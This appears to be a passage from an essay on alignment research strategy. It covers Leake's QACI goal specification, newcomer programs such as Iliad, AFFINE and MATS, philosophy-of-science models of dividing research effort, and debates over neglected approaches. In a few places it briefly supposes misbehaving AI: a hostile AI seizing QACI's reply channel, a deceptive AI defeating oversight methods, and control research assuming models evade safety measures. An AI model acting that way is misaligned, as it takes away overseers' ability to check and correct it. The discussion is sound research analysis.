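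In QACI, a computer generates a one-gigabyte file of random data for a person, who thinks for a day and sends back a reply. The file identifies that day, because nothing else in the universe is likely to contain the same data. The AI must maximize whatever goal the person would have sent back if the file had instead contained the question of what the AI's goal should be. If one day isn't enough, the hypothetical reply can be a formula that calls for another such day, with the first day's notes in place of the question, and so on for as many days as it takes. Since the real day is already in the past, the AI can't manipulate the person into choosing an easier goal.

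Leake and Persson later turned this into mathematics, and much of the difficulty lay in defining "that file, on that computer" without using any words. Their definition ranges over possible universes and over pairs of programs. One program splits the state of a universe into the file and everything else, and the other puts the state back together with a different file. Simpler and faster programs get more weight, and so do those whose altered world shares more of its past with the real one. Each hypothesis *h* about the universe and the location of the file yields a function *u_h* that scores the AI's possible actions. In the simplest version the AI looks for the action *a* with the highest weighted total:

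U(a) = Σ P(h) · u_h(a)

Readers raised serious objections. One asked what would happen if hypotheses in which something hostile supplies the answers received 5% of the probability. In a weighted total they would influence every decision, whereas picking one hypothesis at random would give a 95% chance of avoiding them. The same reader argued that the replies can't use a language rich enough to describe the whole process, because the person could then write "one minus whatever this process returns", and the definition would contradict itself. Another worried that someone in the simulated world might build a dangerous AI that seizes the reply channel. Leake suggested having a thousand slightly different copies of the person check one another, but conceded that this probably wouldn't stop such an AI.

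The largest gap is in the other half of the plan, building an AI that reliably pursues a goal of this kind, which nobody knows how to do. QACI is only a specification. Leake's index of the research, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, includes separate groups of posts on locating the file and on how such an AI would run over time. Leake later described a simpler version without the random file, which would identify the person as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer. In a later post, Leake treats hostile hypotheses as a crux for this whole way of designing goals.

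Whether this agenda is radically different depends on the comparison. Most alignment researchers in 2023 were trying to make existing kinds of AI safer, and Leake thought that approach was misguided from the start. But Orthogonal largely shared the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of AI risk, and the institute was one of the oldest organizations in the field. Kosoy's PreDCA proposal inspired QACI, and one early reader called QACI a minor variation on Christiano's idea of a person who consults simulated copies of themselves. Shimi's list of existing approaches included both Kosoy and Christiano. By his standard, QACI is probably an original proposal within a known tradition.

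QACI resembles Christiano's work, but Leake does not seem to have got the idea from him. When a reader asked whether QACI was basically the same as one of Christiano's schemes, Leake replied that every explanation of that scheme had been hard to get through. Shimi had hoped that people who hadn't absorbed the existing agendas would find new ones, but Leake seems to have come close to an existing agenda while knowing little about it.

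Leake's starting point, an AI whose only goal is to run a program that people have designed in advance, also appeared very early in the program, in a post for Refine's first blog day. Leake wrote a follow-up, *goal program bricks*, for the same day. The ten-week cycle of feedback had barely begun, so the idea probably didn't originate at Refine, and Leake probably arrived with at least parts of it. Refine may still have helped Leake develop the idea, since QACI came later and built on these posts.

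### Iliad and the other participants

At least two others stayed in the field. Linda Linsefors was a mentor at the 2026 AFFINE seminar on alignment theory. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has worked on Iliad, an organization for applied mathematics in alignment that holds conferences and trains newcomers.

Iliad began two training programs in 2026 that grew out of a pilot residency with PIBBSS. Its first call for applications, *Announcing*, said that a month-long course would cover topics from learning theory to agent foundations, and that a three-month fellowship in London would support individual research under a mentor. Iliad sought people with outstanding ability in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but did not require a doctorate.

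Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the call for the second half of the year, added courses in Berkeley and London and a fellowship from 7 September to 4 December, with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad would choose applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. It later announced three more fellowship cohorts to start before the end of the year, arguing that there was little time left and newcomers should enter the field as soon as possible. Short timelines had led Shimi to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022, when he decided that he could not leave the problem to new people.

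In Shimi's terms, the fellowship is closer to an accelerated PhD than to Refine. The broad course may keep newcomers from learning only one mentor's view of the problem, but selecting for mathematical strength favors one kind of thinker. Shimi had argued that much good conceptual work needed only basic mathematics.

### Whether other programs filled the gap

When Shimi closed Refine, he expected other programs to do much of its work. MATS (formerly SERI MATS) was growing, and Conjecture was the financial sponsor for its London cohort. Shimi had shared his ideas with the organizers, and told a reader he thought a future round would cover productive mistakes and include a short reading list from the history of science. He also had the impression that MATS was starting to give participants a broader view of the field alongside their mentor's.

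He did not expect MATS to reach people with very different backgrounds, which he considered the main thing Refine could still have added. He looked to PIBBSS for that, but had some doubts because even PIBBSS had struggled to attract people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has tried to widen the pool by inviting people from evolutionary biology, sociology, economics, law and neurology to get in touch. But its 2026 fellowship with Iliad drew on mathematics, physics and computer science. Shimi's expectation therefore held up better for the number of places than for the variety of people filling them. Between 2022 and 2026, mathematicians gained far more new ways into alignment research than sociologists, whom Shimi had failed to reach.

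AFFINE came closer to Refine's original purpose. It brought thirty people together for a month in 2026 to look for new ways of framing the alignment problem. Its organizers thought that promising newcomers adopt an existing frame and work on the more tractable problems inside it, because funding and status reward work that outsiders can easily evaluate and most training programs expect results within months. They also had an argument that Shimi didn't have in 2022. AI systems were becoming very good at well-specified problems with clear tests, so the organizers expected finding good questions to become the bottleneck for human researchers.

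Their method differed from Refine's in two ways. The organizers asked for no finished research, and told participants that nobody could make significant headway on such questions in a month. Participants at first refused to believe this and tried to guess what the organizers really wanted. The organizers also relied less on mentors, because good ones are scarce and close supervision can discourage independence. Participants used an app to list the topics they could explain, and mostly taught one another. This avoided Refine's dependence on one person's judgment, although thirty people with mostly technical backgrounds could still share blind spots.

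A month after the seminar, participants gave average ratings of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. Refine's participants had been just as positive in their leaving survey, but Shimi had still scored the program at zero. AFFINE's organizers put little weight on their own numbers and said they could not measure what they most wanted, which was for participants to think freely without worrying about output.

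## The debate over spreading or concentrating research effort, 2022 to 2026

The case for variety in alignment research depends partly on how likely different approaches are to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten approaches, each with a 5% chance of working. If each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

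Now suppose all ten approaches rest on one assumption, for example that dangerous AI will resemble current machine learning, and that this assumption has a 30% chance of being true. For each approach to keep its 5% overall chance of working, it must have a one in six chance if the assumption holds. The probability that at least one works is then 0.3 × (1 − (5/6)^10), or about 25%. Adding more approaches that rest on the same assumption can never raise this probability above 30%.

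Unusual ideas will often be worse, though. Ten independent approaches with a 1% chance each have slightly under a 10% chance of producing at least one success, so replacing the correlated ten with these would lower the overall chance of success. They would need about a 2.9% chance each to match the correlated ten. Variety therefore helps only if the gain from lower correlation outweighs the loss in quality.

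The case for variety looks stronger if the field keeps its ten approaches and adds one. An eleventh approach resting on the shared assumption would add only about 0.8 percentage points. An independent approach would need only a 1.1% chance of working to add as much, so it could be less than a quarter as promising and still be the better addition. This supports a small program like Refine much more than it supports redirecting the whole field.

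All of this assumes that an approach is a complete solution that either works or doesn't. Shimi's argument relied on the value of productive mistakes, which the chance of a single success doesn't measure. Philosophers of science have built models that come somewhat closer to measuring it.

### Models of divided research

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher described how scientists might choose among rival approaches to one problem. Each weighs an approach's chance of success against the number of people already working on it, because they can expect less of the credit when more people share it. Ambitious scientists will therefore leave the best approach when it gets crowded and try a less promising one. Under certain assumptions, a field can divide its effort well even if everyone in it is selfish.

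This suits a race toward a definite answer, such as the structure of DNA, and alignment is a bit like that. But the scientists in Kitcher's model have a fair idea of each approach's chances and are rewarded for solving the problem, whereas alignment researchers get jobs and grants long before anyone can tell whether they have solved anything.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who don't know the odds in advance. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid represents an approach, which is a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills. The scientists start at random places on the flat part and see only their immediate surroundings.

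Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for how scientists move. Independent scientists climb when they can and ignore everyone else. Followers prefer squares that others have already visited, and mavericks prefer squares that nobody has. The mavericks did far better than the other two groups. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers also raised the share of worthwhile squares explored from 17% to 28%, apparently because passing mavericks led stuck followers to better squares.

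In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in the original code for two of the three rules behind this result, which had seemed to support having more unusual researchers. A follower should have moved to a visited square only if it was better than the current one, but the code also allowed a move to one that was equally good. On flat ground, a lone follower would therefore move back and forth between two squares forever. Independent scientists on flat ground stood still 98% of the time.

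Repairing the rules removed most of the difference between them. The table gives the results for groups of ten.

| Rule | Found both peaks, Weisberg and Muldoon | Average cycles needed | Found both peaks, Alexander and colleagues | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | None succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

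The benefit to followers disappeared too. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the worthwhile squares when working alone and 21% when working alongside 50 mavericks. The total still rose, but only because of what the mavericks explored.

Alexander and colleagues also point out that scientists can divide their labor by working on different approaches or by choosing approaches in different ways, and that one doesn't require the other. In one simulation, all the scientists followed the same rule of steering away from close neighbors, and groups of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 cycles, compared with 54 for mavericks. So a field can spread out without recruiting unusual people, provided its members avoid approaches close to those of others. This complicates the case for Refine, which Shimi designed to bring in people who think differently.

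However, everyone in these simulations sees the same grid, whereas Shimi thought unusual people would notice things that others couldn't. Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 model is closer to his idea, because each searcher describes the possible solutions in its own language. They found that diverse groups can outperform groups of the best individual problem-solvers.

Two smooth hills are also an easy landscape to search. Alexander and colleagues tested harder landscapes, in which the value of each belief depends on several others, so a change that helps one scientist may hurt another. Copying colleagues' improvements gave no real benefit when those values were random, but it made progress much faster when they were correlated, in one case cutting the average number of steps from 995 to 253. Which strategy is best therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers don't know.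 Shimi's *Levels of Pluralism* had left much the same question open.

Later models are more favorable to diversity. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed some of the original results to implausible modeling choices and built a landscape where explorers and followers complement each other, though not under all conditions. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity helps only when the problem is hard enough. Alignment is probably hard enough if Shimi was right about even half of his six missing assumptions.

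### When to give up on an idea

Kevin Zollman's 2010 model describes how a community can abandon a good idea. Doctors choose between an old drug that works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for 50.1%, but nobody knows the new one is better. In each round, every doctor treats a batch of patients with whichever drug looks better so far and shares the results with some colleagues. If a run of unlucky results leads every doctor to stop using the new drug, nobody will discover the mistake, because using the old drug produces no evidence about the new one.

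Zollman found that doctors with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug, because one unlucky result didn't immediately persuade everybody. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect. But doctors who had both few connections and strong opinions might never agree. The useful kind of diversity is temporary and lasts long enough for people to test the options properly.

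Zollman used stomach ulcers as a historical example of results spreading too fast. A 1954 study by Eddy Palmer seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and doctors believed for decades that acid was the cause. The example is a poor one because researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

The advice to communicate less has also held up badly. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the model with other numbers in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that fewer connections helped only small communities with little data and options that were hard to tell apart. With six doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the advantage of sparse connections shrank to about 2 percentage points, and at 53% it disappeared. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the sparse network was right in 100% of runs and the fully connected one in 99.12%,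 but the sparse network took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

Temporary disagreement was still beneficial after these changes. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to teams in general and argues that stubbornness, noisy communication and sparse contact can all help by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

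Conceptual alignment research in 2022 was a small field with very little data and no agreed way to compare agendas, so it arguably fell within the narrow range where isolation helps. Shimi's plan to keep newcomers out of established agendas was a way of cutting connections between researchers. But the doctors in Zollman's model see whether their patients recover, while alignment researchers can't yet test their ideas on the systems they are most worried about. Without that feedback, disagreement may just continue.

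Rosenstock and colleagues instead recommend having people deliberately test the option they don't currently favor. In alignment, this could mean paying established researchers to spend some of their time on approaches they don't believe in. That would probably cost less than training newcomers, although Shimi might reply that established researchers would still see those approaches through their own assumptions.

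### The same few ideas

The models also start from a fixed list of possible approaches, but somebody has to think of those approaches. On 9 September 2022, midway through Refine, John Wentworth, one of the program's outside judges, questioned whether newcomers would do so. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), he discussed the suggestion that funders should back nearly everyone who wants to try alignment, as venture capitalists back many startups in the hope of a few big successes. This works only if the bets are uncorrelated, and Wentworth thought they weren't.

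Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, for instance by pointing out flaws in another AI's plans. Newcomers who prefer theory tend to reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior, and he had started with one of those himself. He thought most people took about five years to get from these first ideas to something plausibly useful.

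If that is roughly right, a three-month program had little chance of producing radically new agendas, however well Shimi ran it. Bricman's proposal at Refine, in which one model judges the morality of another's actions, resembles the idea Wentworth considered most common. But Wentworth's 75% figure is about people from machine learning, and is almost no evidence about the linguists and sociologists Shimi wanted but didn't get.

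Wentworth thought people could shorten the five years by attacking their own plans. In his MATS group that summer, participants looked for holes in each other's proposals and practiced predicting what he would say about them. Most changed direction several times. He estimated that this had saved the typical participant about three years, though he was evaluating his own teaching and called all these figures tentative impressions. He also expected people to develop more slowly at organizations with one specific agenda than at places like Conjecture, where colleagues disagreed about the problem.

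Evan Hubinger, another of Refine's judges, saw the common ideas as entire research topics that nobody yet knew how to make work, not as bad ideas. If he was right, ten people with the same first idea could still do quite different work, and the bets would be less correlated than they look.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, worried about the exercise of predicting a mentor's objections. He thought the field had probably suffered from too many people thinking in a crude version of the terms used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wentworth replied that the exercise was meant to keep the mentor's model separate from one's own. Participants sometimes told him that their model of him had predicted an objection he raised, which implied that they had disagreed with it and gone ahead anyway.

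### Looking under the streetlight

By December 2024 Wentworth was much gloomier. In his essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, he claimed that most safety researchers now worked on what was easy, whether or not it mattered for survival. The essay's central image is the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

His main explanation was selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field can fill with people like Bob without anyone being dishonest.

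This is close to the reverse of Kitcher's model, in which scientists leave crowded approaches because they want credit for the final answer. Bob gets credit for visible progress, and a crowded approach may well offer more of it. The story is plausible and fits Conjecture's trouble explaining its work to funders, but it doesn't show that Bob is wrong. Wentworth admitted that under his model the easy problems could also be the right ones, and he referred readers elsewhere for the arguments that they aren't.

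He also thought that when people see no way to begin on the hardest part of a problem, they avoid it and find a justification afterward. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who in his experience did see ways to begin, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Shimi and Wentworth agreed that the field neglected the hard part of alignment, but they wanted to recruit almost opposite kinds of people. A community of physicists would be less correlated with the rest of the field, but its members would largely think like one another and like Wentworth, who was already working on alignment.

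Replies to Wentworth's essay were mixed. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the former Refine participant, had helped organize the Iliad conference, which Wentworth cited as a good example. He shared some of the concerns but thought blanket dismissals were silly, and he called research on debate vitally important. A later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritization of solvable problems, and that most work in many fields is poor anyway. Another reviewer liked the essay but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution.

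One reader blamed MIRI for part of the problem. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all work of that kind was doomed. Zollman's doctors behave in much the same way, all giving up on a drug because of a few colleagues' bad results.

### Arguments for building on existing work

Some people thought researchers shouldn't be looking for new paradigms. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments rather than theory, often through crude tricks, and that alignment would probably go the same way. Relying on experiments is a reasonable default for systems that people can test, but it depends on the freedom to fail and try again, which Shimi expected alignment researchers to lose.

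A related reply to Wentworth's essay argued that new directions often emerge while people iterate on old ones. On this view, a researcher tests an idea, learns why it fails and proposes a better one, so experiments are a source of variety too. The reply also credited the field's best large-scale insights more to knowledge from other disciplines, such as economics and evolutionary biology, than to the raw talent of physics postdocs. This second point is closer to Shimi's view than to Wentworth's.

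The most direct challenge to Shimi came in a 2023 open letter to the organizers of SERI MATS. The letter called for most effort to go into maturing existing approaches and applying several of them at once. It argued that each approach would cover part of the complexity of human values, and that a combination of more than three or four would cover nearly all of it. In that case, the letter argued, the choice of approaches would matter little as long as they were scientifically sound, and those with momentum were the most likely to be used.

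The argument works if the approaches have different gaps. If they all depend on people being able to recognize bad behavior, a sufficiently deceptive AI could defeat all of them, and adding a fifth wouldn't help. The letter proposed combining quite different methods, including game theory and the design of economic incentives, which makes a shared failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A director of MATS replied that the program did not try to maximize originality. He thought good research came from combining broad knowledge of several disciplines with technical depth and careful thought about how one knows things. But he disagreed with Shimi less than the letter's author did, because he saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms. He also worried that making a model safer generally reduces its performance, so an AI aligned by many methods might lose out to unaligned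 competitors. The letter's author thought there was about a 10% chance that this worry was right. Even a 10% chance would justify having a few people work on something new, and the MATS director described his own views as a portfolio much like this.

### Where the effort goes

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, made neglected approaches its whole strategy. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the space of plausible ideas, and that the dominant agendas might be stuck on local peaks, better than similar ideas but not the best available. It therefore wanted to take "many shots on goal". The company already funded work on brain-computer interfaces from its consulting profits, so it could back odd ideas without first convincing a grantmaker.

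AE Studio's first list had ten ideas. One was to work out how the brain produces empathy and other social behavior, and to build something similar into AI. Another was to use brain signals as feedback for training. Like Shimi, AE Studio wanted to bring in people from overlooked fields such as neuroscience. But it planned to pair its own engineers with researchers who had more ideas than time, so that newcomers would not have to invent an agenda in three months.

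*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a 2025 survey of the field, estimates that this work occupied the equivalent of 15 full-time people. It describes their aim as finding methods that improve both safety and capabilities. Companies would readily adopt such methods, but requiring both improvements rules out many strange ideas, including any that would make an AI safer by making it weaker.

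The survey was Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety. It estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimizing their output. Most of them are in the teams that finish training models at the large AI companies. The estimate is over thirty times AE Studio's number. These 500 probably overlap only partly with the 600 or so technical safety researchers in the separate count for 2025, since otherwise hardly anyone would be left for other safety work.

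Arb Research also listed assumptions behind this work, including that language models might scale up to general intelligence without sudden jumps, that useful capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that deceiving people would be hard for a model without practice. If one of these is badly wrong, much of the work could fail at once, as in the illustration with the shared assumption.

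Not all of the field's work relies on those assumptions. Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies work on control, which assumes the opposite, that early powerful systems are misaligned and trying to get around safety measures. Others try to reverse-engineer models well enough to catch problems even in the worst case. The count may also exaggerate the imbalance, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and admitted that the count mostly captured work that was already easy to write papers about. It would probably not include a researcher three months into an unusual idea.

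Industry pays for most iterative alignment. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds a wider mix, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models and theoretical work on how an AI could learn human preferences. A foundation can't do much about how companies divide their staff, but it can treat those 500 people as already in place and ask what one more grant would add. The relevant threshold in the illustration is then the 1.1% for an eleventh approach, which is much easier to meet than the 2.9% needed to replace all ten.
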